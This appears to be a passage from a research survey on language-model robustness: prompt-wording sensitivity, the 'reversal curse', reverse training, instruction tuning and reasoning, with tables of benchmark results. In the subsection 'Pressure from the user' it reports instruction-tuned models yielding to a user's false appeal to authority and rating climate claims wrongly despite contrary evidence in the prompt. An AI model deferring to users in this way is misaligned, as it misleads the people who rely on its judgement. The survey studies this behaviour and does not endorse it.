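Yukun Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the sensitivity in two stages. They first fine-tuned models on several wordings of each instruction, all with the same correct answer. The models then answered different wordings of an instruction and rated their own answers against the correct one. Further training made the higher-rated answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of matching pairs.

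| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.4 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5 | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6 | 80.2 | 83.9 |

Both Vicuna models reached about GPT-4's level of 83.0%. For Llama 2 7B, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning with a single wording per instruction.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models without using correct answers. They took the answer a model gave to most wordings of a question and trained the model to give that answer to all of them. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 points over 11 datasets. On round 1 of ANLI, agreement rose from 52% to 79%, and the F1 score, which penalises a model for neglecting any label, rose from 39 to 58. But on a test of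 whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11 to 10. The majority answer was often wrong on this test, so the training made the model more consistent without making it more accurate. Hejabi and colleagues also chose answers by comparing likelihoods, so some of the original disagreement may have come from the scoring.

Sadrieh looked at why training on many wordings doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. For 57% of the model's parameters, at least two wordings of an instruction pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging these pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. When all of a model's parameters were trainable, two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Simply adding more wordings to the training data raised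 average accuracy the most, but it did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more stable.

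## Facts learned in one direction only

Rewording a question can also reverse which part of a fact it gives and which part it asks for. In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that GPT-4's training text mostly gave this fact in one order. In a reversal failure, a model that learned "A is B" in training cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". This failure depends on the order of the training text, while shuffling the clues in a logic problem changes the order of the prompt.

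### Invented people

To control what the models had read, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 people, every training sentence gave the name first. For another 30, the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and tested it on the first two groups with new wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter version in percent.

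| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is low partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A model could answer wrongly and still have learned something about the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability the model gave the right name, given the description, with the probability it gave a randomly chosen name. The table averages three training runs per model size. Its figures are natural logarithms, so −10.8 means a probability of about 1 in 50,000.

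| GPT-3 size | Right name | Random name |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 |

None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference in probability between the right name and a random one, and in 11 the right name was slightly less probable. Increasing model size 500-fold did not change this. One unusual run accounts for the lower figures in the last row. Accuracy also stayed near zero with other training settings, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama and with a dataset of 40,000 sentences.

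In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same failure at about the same time. They trained models from scratch, which rules out fine-tuning as the only cause. The training text contained biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name. When the biographies came in several wordings and sentence orders, the models could answer questions such as where someone was born more than 96% of the time. But when the models were asked which person had a given birth date and birthplace, they were right almost 0% of the time, regardless of training method or model size. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave the details before the name.

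### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested facts that models had learned in ordinary pretraining. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered 79% of the questions, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, because a parent may have several children. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs.

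Unlike the other percentage, the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so GPT-4 failed to reverse two thirds of the facts it had just given.

Some of that loss may have other causes. Most of the parents are obscure, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal details about private individuals. Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact appeared in each order in the training data, so Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

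### Why learning one direction leaves out the other

Suppose the training text contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". GPT-3 and similar models predict each word using only the words before it, so training on this sentence adjusts the weights to make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is". It doesn't train the model to produce "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", because the model predicts "Tom Cruise" at the start of the sentence, before the mother's name appears.

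In a consistent set of probabilities, learning one direction would still affect the other:

p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

p(A) × p(B | A) equals p(B) × p(A | B), because both are the probability that A and B occur together. If p(B | A) rises and p(A) and p(B) stay the same, p(A | B) must rise as well. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, point out that ordinary training does not enforce this equation. The model calculates p(B | A) and p(A | B) from different inputs, so training it to predict B from A can leave p(A | B) wrong.

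Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out for a very simple model that predicts one word from one other word:

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

Here *x* and *y* are lists of numbers that represent the two words, and Θ is a table of weights. In the simplest case, each word has its own row and column. The score for "John" after "Tom" is in Tom's row and John's column, and the score for "Tom" after "John" is in John's row and Tom's column. Training on "Tom → John" raises the first score but doesn't change the second.

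They also proved a more general result for long, random word lists. The error on the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the error on the reverse stays high, even if the model has seen every other pair in both directions. This matches the experiment with invented people, where the third group did not help either. Their proofs cover only this model and a one-layer version of the design behind GPT, but experiments with several layers had consistent results.

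However, the models' design alone doesn't make this failure inevitable. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that even a one-layer model can learn to reverse facts if its training data take a suitable form. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on such data reversed about 50% of facts, compared with almost none when trained on the forward statements alone.

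### The same fact in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt, along with three solved examples, and asked for it in the other direction. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not reverse these facts from memory. With the fact in the prompt, every size scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.7% in one of the two directions.

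This test might require little more than copying a name from the previous sentence. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made it harder by putting all the training sentences in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt. The model still reversed the facts almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning on the same sentences, it scored close to zero.

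That near-zero score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four names, so a failure to recall doesn't fully explain it. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. This bias could hide some knowledge of the reverse direction. A later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash removed this problem by training the model to produce all the names, but it still failed on the reversals.

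Small models may fail even when the prompt states the fact. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, after reading a sentence about a father and son, preferred the wrong name when the question reversed their order. Mistral, a later model, does not seem to have this problem.

### Training on reversed text

If the order of the training text causes the failure, training on both orders should remove it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text and a reversed copy of it. Reversing the word order turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model can't easily turn back into a name. So they also tried reversing the text with names kept intact, and cutting it at random into segments of up to 25 words or word pieces and reversing only the order of the segments.

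The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama 2 7B on questions about invented people. Every question reverses the order in which the model learned the fact.

| Fine-tuning text | Give the name from the description | Give the description from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plus reversed text with names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Plus reversed text in random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

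Keeping names intact during the reversal helps only when the answer is a name. A description is longer, and the reversal breaks it up unless a single segment happens to contain all of it.

The gains were much smaller for real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, the best reversed-text model found the right name 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same computing power. Half of that computing power went to the reversed copies, so the reversed-text model trained on half as much original text. It averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model. The random-segment version averaged 48.8% on the benchmarks but found only 6.6% of the celebrities.

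Lampinen and colleagues used a model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt to improve its training data. They gave a model the training sentences in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model then reversed facts about as well as a model with all the sentences in its prompt. This method needs extra computation for every new set of facts.

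### Predicting words in any order

Another remedy changes what the model has to predict. Using the context on both sides, as BERT does, may not avoid the problem, because BERT's training always hides the same small share of the text. Kitouni and colleagues argue that part of a long name then usually stays visible, so the model seldom has to produce the whole name from the description. They instead hid a randomly chosen share of the text each time, from almost none to almost all.

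The table gives forward and backward accuracy in percent. In the artificial task, models learned pairs of random codes. In the Wikipedia task, they learned facts from articles and answered questions about them.

| Training method | Artificial task | Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 100 / 0 | 14 / 4.3 |
| Hide a fixed share | 21 / 22 | 3.4 / 2.7 |
| Hide a varying share | 100 / 100 | 11 / 7.9 |

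Varying the share solved the artificial task, but on Wikipedia facts it raised backward accuracy by less than four points and lowered forward accuracy by three. All three models in the last column had only 100 million parameters. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the same articles, scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward. Fine-tuning had barely changed its backward score.

Masked diffusion language models also learn from text with a varying share of the words hidden. They generate text by filling in hidden words over several steps, in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tries to explain why these models suffer less from the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learned to fill in missing passages, gave about 80% of names from their descriptions after learning them name first, while Llama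 gave none.

These models may not have learned that the two statements express the same fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that training models to predict hidden words works only if they have to predict the name itself at some point. The models appeared to store the two directions separately. The remedies therefore seem to teach models the second direction too, but not how to derive it from the first.

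A model that reversed every relationship would make other mistakes, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues tested one-way relationships like this, a model trained on text with the names swapped wrongly inferred the reverse 44% of the time. Marking the swapped text with separators reduced this to zero.

### Do people find the reverse question harder?

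The reversal failure counts as brittleness only if people find both directions about equally easy, and they don't for memorised sequences. Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people recalled lists less well in reverse. One of Golovneva and colleagues' examples is weak evidence of brittleness for the same reason. GPT-4 correctly identified which line follows another in the US national anthem but got the preceding line wrong, and many people would have to sing the verse from the start to find it.

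People can normally recall a single fact in either direction. Someone who has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. People may be slower or less accurate in reverse, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human result as extreme as the models' complete failure. They did not give people the questions they gave the models, so how much direction matters for people on those questions is unknown. It could matter considerably for the questions about celebrities' parents, because a parent's name is much less familiar than the celebrity's.

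### Models of 2025 and 2026

Web text often states a well-known fact in both orders, which hides the failure. Golovneva and colleagues note that most facts are rare and may appear only once, so more web text won't cover all of them in both orders.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap remains for facts from Wikipedia. They wrote questions in both directions about 2,150 facts, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. To separate facts a model lacked from facts it had but failed to recall, they first checked whether the model could complete each fact when given the preceding text of the article.

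On the facts it could complete, GPT-5 without reasoning answered 82.9% of the questions in the article's order and 74% of the reversed ones. All 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reversed questions. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from nine points to two. Reasoning did not narrow the gap for the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for reasoning and were only told to think step by step.

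Larger models knew more of the facts, but a larger share of their remaining failures were failures to reverse a fact. Small models mostly failed in both directions. Of the facts the larger models did not fully know, they could give 40% to 50% in the article's order but not in reverse.

With four answers to choose from, the models did no worse on reversed questions than on the others, and nine of the 13 did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but can't always retrieve it. But a simpler explanation is that a model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk, which uses only the direction it learned.

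A stricter test uses facts that a model has certainly read in only one order. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented people from the 2023 study. It failed completely on reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. The same model showed no disadvantage on Wikipedia facts, probably more because it had read them in both orders than because it could reverse them.

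Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason about what it had learned. Its score rose well above zero but stayed far below its score with the facts in the prompt, and its accuracy on a single attempt was still low. In one successful answer, the model guessed names and checked them in the direction it had learned. Asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and at least 16 other people, along with what each was known for, before it reached the right one.

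Guessing works when there are only 120 names to try, as there were here. The researchers had also trained the model to produce those names at random. Guessing would be much less practical for identifying an obscure person among millions. The model also made mistakes when checking its guesses.

Reasoning helped more when the model could reach the answer through other facts. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it conclude that eagles are birds. Lampinen and colleagues had already found some success on such questions after ordinary fine-tuning. In the 2026 experiments, only reversals without other facts to reason from remained hard.

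Search hides the failure more thoroughly than reasoning does. A search tool puts the relevant page in the prompt, and even GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt, so people who use a model with search may never notice the problem. The failure still matters when a model has to answer from memory, for example about facts a company added by fine-tuning.

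## Instruction tuning, reasoning and size compared as sources of robustness

GPT-3 scored about 40% on round 3 of Adversarial NLI in 2020. By late 2026, Grok 4.7 averaged 78% over the three rounds. Grok's developers trained it on newer text, tuned it to follow instructions and trained it to reason before answering. Its training data may also include NLI questions like those in the test. Comparing the two models can't show which of these differences raised the score. Isolating the effect of one difference requires pairs of models, or of prompts, that are otherwise as similar as possible.

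### Instruction tuning without NLI examples

FLAN and T0, two instruction-tuned models from 2021, come close to such a test because their developers left every NLI dataset out of the tuning. Wei and colleagues built FLAN from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. Webson, Raffel and colleagues built T0 from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021). T0++ is the same model tuned on more datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on ANLI with no solved examples in the prompt.

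| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-PT, before tuning | 39.6 | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| FLAN | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| T5, before tuning | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| T0 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| T0++ | 47.1 | 42.2 | 44.1 |

FLAN and T0 gained 4 to 11 points per round. On round 3, FLAN beat a BERT-large model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 43%. Memorised questions probably don't explain this, because FLAN scored 45.3% with one prompt template on the 718 round 3 questions that shared no long run of words with its training text, compared with 44.2% on the whole round.

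Both comparisons change more than one thing, so part of the gain may come from understanding the request rather than the sentences. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN plain instructions, which its base model, LaMDA-PT, could not use well, and gave LaMDA-PT the prompts written for GPT-3. T0 and its base model received the same prompts, but the base model scored no better than guessing, perhaps because it did not recognise the task.

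T0's tuning data also included QQP, PAWS and reading-comprehension questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Webson and colleagues defend using paraphrase data by arguing that a paraphrase requires each sentence to entail the other. One of them checked ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. Wei and colleagues were more cautious and left paraphrase datasets out of the tuning data when they tested NLI.

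Instruction tuning raised LaMDA-PT's accuracy on ANLI but widened the gap between ANLI and ordinary MNLI questions. With a few solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.8% on MNLI, but only from 39.0% to 44.2% on round 1 of ANLI, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 17. The untuned model's gap was small because it did poorly on both tests. Gains on paraphrase tests were more even. A version of FLAN tuned without paraphrase or NLI data gained 15 points on QQP and 13 on the Wikipedia version of PAWS, where it reached 66.2%, compared with 91.9% for a T5 model fine-tuned on PAWS.

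Some of FLAN's gain over LaMDA-PT came from training on many tasks, even without instructions. LaMDA-PT averaged 47.0% over five NLI test sets. A version tuned on FLAN's datasets with the instructions removed averaged 50.5%, and FLAN averaged 56.2%. The instructions account for more than half of the improvement.

The two studies differ on how large a model must be to benefit from instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues found that tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on new types of task but harmed those of 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that a small model uses up its capacity on the tuning tasks. T0 improved with only 11 billion parameters, which Webson and colleagues attribute to T5's different pretraining and to their more varied prompts. The 3-billion-parameter T0 improved on some other tasks but stayed at chance on all three rounds of ANLI.

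### Models tuned on ANLI itself

Later Flan models don't offer the same evidence. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which covers more than 1,800 tasks, including all three rounds of ANLI. A high ANLI score from either model is therefore comparable to that of a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and can't show that instruction tuning carries over to unfamiliar NLI questions.

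The collection also includes the datasets used for FLAN, among them SNLI and MNLI. Training on these datasets rewards the word-overlap shortcut, so instruction tuning could well have strengthened Flan-PaLM's reliance on it. This may explain why Flan-PaLM did worse than untuned PaLM on every kind of non-entailed question in HANS. But nobody has retrained the model without MNLI to check, and MNLI is a small part of the mixture. The quality of NLI data may matter too, since T5-11B kept its accuracy across HANS after training on WANLI.

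Longpre and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the form of the prompts. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 once on the full collection and once without the prompts that contain solved examples, then tested both versions on eight tasks from the training mixture, four of them NLI. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Tuning data | Tested without examples | Tested with examples |
|---|---|---|
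| Full collection | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| No prompts with solved examples | 72.5 | 62.2 |

When the model was tuned only on prompts without examples, it lost more than 12 points on test prompts that included them, even though examples normally help. Tuning can thus remove a model's sensitivity to formats in its training data, but it doesn't automatically prepare the model for other formats.

Training on more tasks improved accuracy on new tasks for all but the smallest model. On the eight familiar tasks, accuracy peaked at about 200 training tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and declined less. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that small models run out of capacity.

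None of these tuning methods used human preferences. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences improved answers to open-ended requests but lowered accuracy on many traditional language tasks. Such training could therefore make a model more helpful in conversation without making it more reliable on tests like these.

### The same model before and after tuning

*The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) measured whether instruction tuning makes a model's answers more stable when the prompt changes. It compared Meta's LLaMA base models with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA further trained on instructions, at 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters.

 

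Each model answered 600 ANLI questions in 96 versions of the prompt. The versions differed in the wording of the instruction, the number of solved examples and the mix of labels among them. Some took their examples from QQP instead of ANLI. Weber and colleagues measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions that receive the same answer in both versions, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means the answers never change, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

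Alpaca was generally more consistent than LLaMA, and of the two, only Alpaca became more consistent with size. The highest κ for any model and any one change was still 0.75, equivalent to a different answer to one question in six if the model used the three labels equally often. Accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the prompt.

Some changes in a model's answers are not failures. A model should answer NLI questions differently when its prompt contains ANLI examples instead of QQP examples, because QQP examples don't show it how to do NLI. In a preliminary test that varied only the instruction, consistency generally rose with both model size and instruction tuning. Larger base models may therefore be more robust to new wording but not to unhelpful examples, which lowered the accuracy of the larger models most.

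### Unfamiliar instructions

Instruction tuning exposes a model to particular wordings, and the model may come to depend on them. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for existing tasks. They compared these with instructions from the models' tuning data on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

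| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |

These five losses average 3.8 points, although Sun and colleagues describe the average loss as more than five. Much of Alpaca's loss comes from tasks with several categories, where every size of the model lost at least 14 points. On MMLU, the new instructions resembled the familiar ones, and most models lost less than a point.

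In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the larger Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for a different task than with a new instruction for the correct task. The familiar instruction asked for the same form of answer, so the model could still give a usable one. This suggests that the model relied partly on recognising a pattern from training.

Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the performance loss did not shrink consistently with size. They note that models above 175 billion parameters might behave differently.

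Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, kept the input sentences fixed and changed the task format. The models had to identify how two names in a sentence, such as a person and an employer, were related. They had trained on one format, multiple-choice questions, during instruction tuning, but not on the other, a classification task. Averaged over four datasets, the unfamiliar format lowered the F1 score of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 by about 10 points and that of the 3-billion-parameter version by 3.

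The larger model therefore lost more. Familiarity alone does not explain the difference, because the multiple-choice format presents each relation as a sentence, while the other format uses labels such as "per:employee_of", which people might also find harder.

Tuning on more varied prompts may make models less sensitive to wording. Contributors to T0 wrote prompts in many styles, including one in which a Quora administrator asks whether two questions can be merged. When Webson and colleagues raised the average number of prompts per dataset from one to 5.7, the spread of scores between wordings fell on seven of 11 test datasets. Adding more datasets did not reliably reduce the spread. But Wei and colleagues found that extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN's accuracy, so the variety of prompts may matter more than their number.

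### Pressure from the user

A model that follows instructions well may also follow a user who is wrong. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 770 claims from US government climate reports. Nineteen models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters had to choose the confidence level, from low to very high, that each claim had in the reports. In some prompts, the user cited researchers who favoured a wrong level and asked the model to rate the claim accordingly.

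The table gives accuracy in percent under that appeal to authority, as the prompt included more of the report.

| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus authors' confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

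Without pressure, Mistral scored 52.9% from the claim alone and Qwen 50.5%. Deferring to the user is not clearly a mistake in the claim-only condition, because the prompt contains no evidence against what the researchers supposedly said. In the last column, two of the four models were wrong more than half the time, which is more troubling because the authors' statement describes their confidence in the same terms as the answer options.

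Koneru and colleagues conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with size. With the claim alone, the smallest Gemma 3 scored 54.2% both with and without the appeal to authority, while the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions fell to 0% when the appeal was added. But 53.9% of the claims are labeled "high", so a model that always gave that answer would score almost the same as the smallest Gemma. That model's score probably held steady because it ignored both the user and the claim. Among larger models, Qwen2.5 scored 7.4% at 7 billion parameters and 36% at 32 billion, so size may help once a model can do the task.

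All 19 models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning caused the deference. It can't show the effect of reasoning either, because it scored the probabilities of the answer letters without letting any model write its reasoning first. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning spread their probability over more of the options than similar Qwen models did, but this is a poor guide to how they would answer after working through the evidence.

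### Reasoning in the same model

Reasoning is easier to isolate, because researchers can prompt the same model to answer directly or to give an explanation first. Honda and Oka tried several such prompts with GPT-4o on ANLI, each with eight solved examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| "Think step by step" | 74.9 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
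| One explanation per example | 75.6 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| The same, with three sampled answers combined | 76.0 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| An explanation for every label | 77.4 | 67.6 | 67.7 |

Just asking GPT-4o to think step by step produced about two thirds of the largest gain. Explaining every label added roughly two more points, but results varied by about that much between random draws of examples and questions, so this extra benefit is less certain.

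Honda and Oka's examples suggest how explaining all three labels helps. When GPT-4o explained only one label, it often chose "neutral" because the premise did not state the hypothesis outright. Explaining all three led it to look for conclusions it could infer from the premise, such as the year a football player's career ended. The prompt had to include worked examples of this, because GPT-4o usually wrote an ordinary step-by-step explanation when it was only asked to consider each label.

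The next table compares direct answers with explanations for every label in all five models.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 → 90.3 | 88.1 → 88.9 | 64.4 → 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 → 82.7 | 86.9 → 88.4 | 67.5 → 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 → 84.0 | 73.1 → 85.4 | 63.5 → 69.4 |
| Phi-4 | 85.5 → 80.5 | 81.0 → 84.5 | 63.9 → 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion-parameter version) | 59.6 → 66.1 | 74.7 → 81.7 | 51.6 → 55.1 |

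Every model improved on both challenge sets, but four of the five got worse on SNLI. Most of the change in Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap between SNLI and HANS comes from its seven-point drop on SNLI. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in all the prompts, so the other models may have benefited from its reasoning as well as their own.

Newer models allow a closer comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off, and the results depend on the test. Reasoning helped GPT-5 with reversed questions and GPT-5.4 with stacked negations, but it hurt GPT-5.4 on questions with "all" and "some" and made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5's sensitivity to typos. Reasoning also doesn't seem to stop a model from using dataset cues, since Grok 4.7 still used them when the nouns were missing.

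### The evidence for each factor

The table lists the closest comparison for each factor. Confidence ratings are higher when little else changed in the comparison and when the result seems to apply widely.

| Factor | Best controlled evidence | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, both fine-tuned on MNLI | From 77% to 92% on HANS questions where word overlap misleads | High for this shortcut; low for changes to the prompt |
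| Instruction tuning | T0 and its base model, from Webson and colleagues; Alpaca and LLaMA, from Weber and colleagues | 5 to 11 points on ANLI; more consistent answers | Moderate, since some of the gain may come from recognising the task |
| Practice with a prompt format | T5 tuned with and without solved examples, from Longpre and colleagues | From 62% to 75% when the test prompt contains examples | High for familiar formats; low for new ones |
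| Training on the test's own task | BERT with and without PAWS training pairs | From 33% to 85% on PAWS | High for that test; low for any other |
| Reasoning before answering | GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, from Honda and Oka | About 4 points on ANLI | Moderate for ANLI; low elsewhere, because results range from large gains to large losses |
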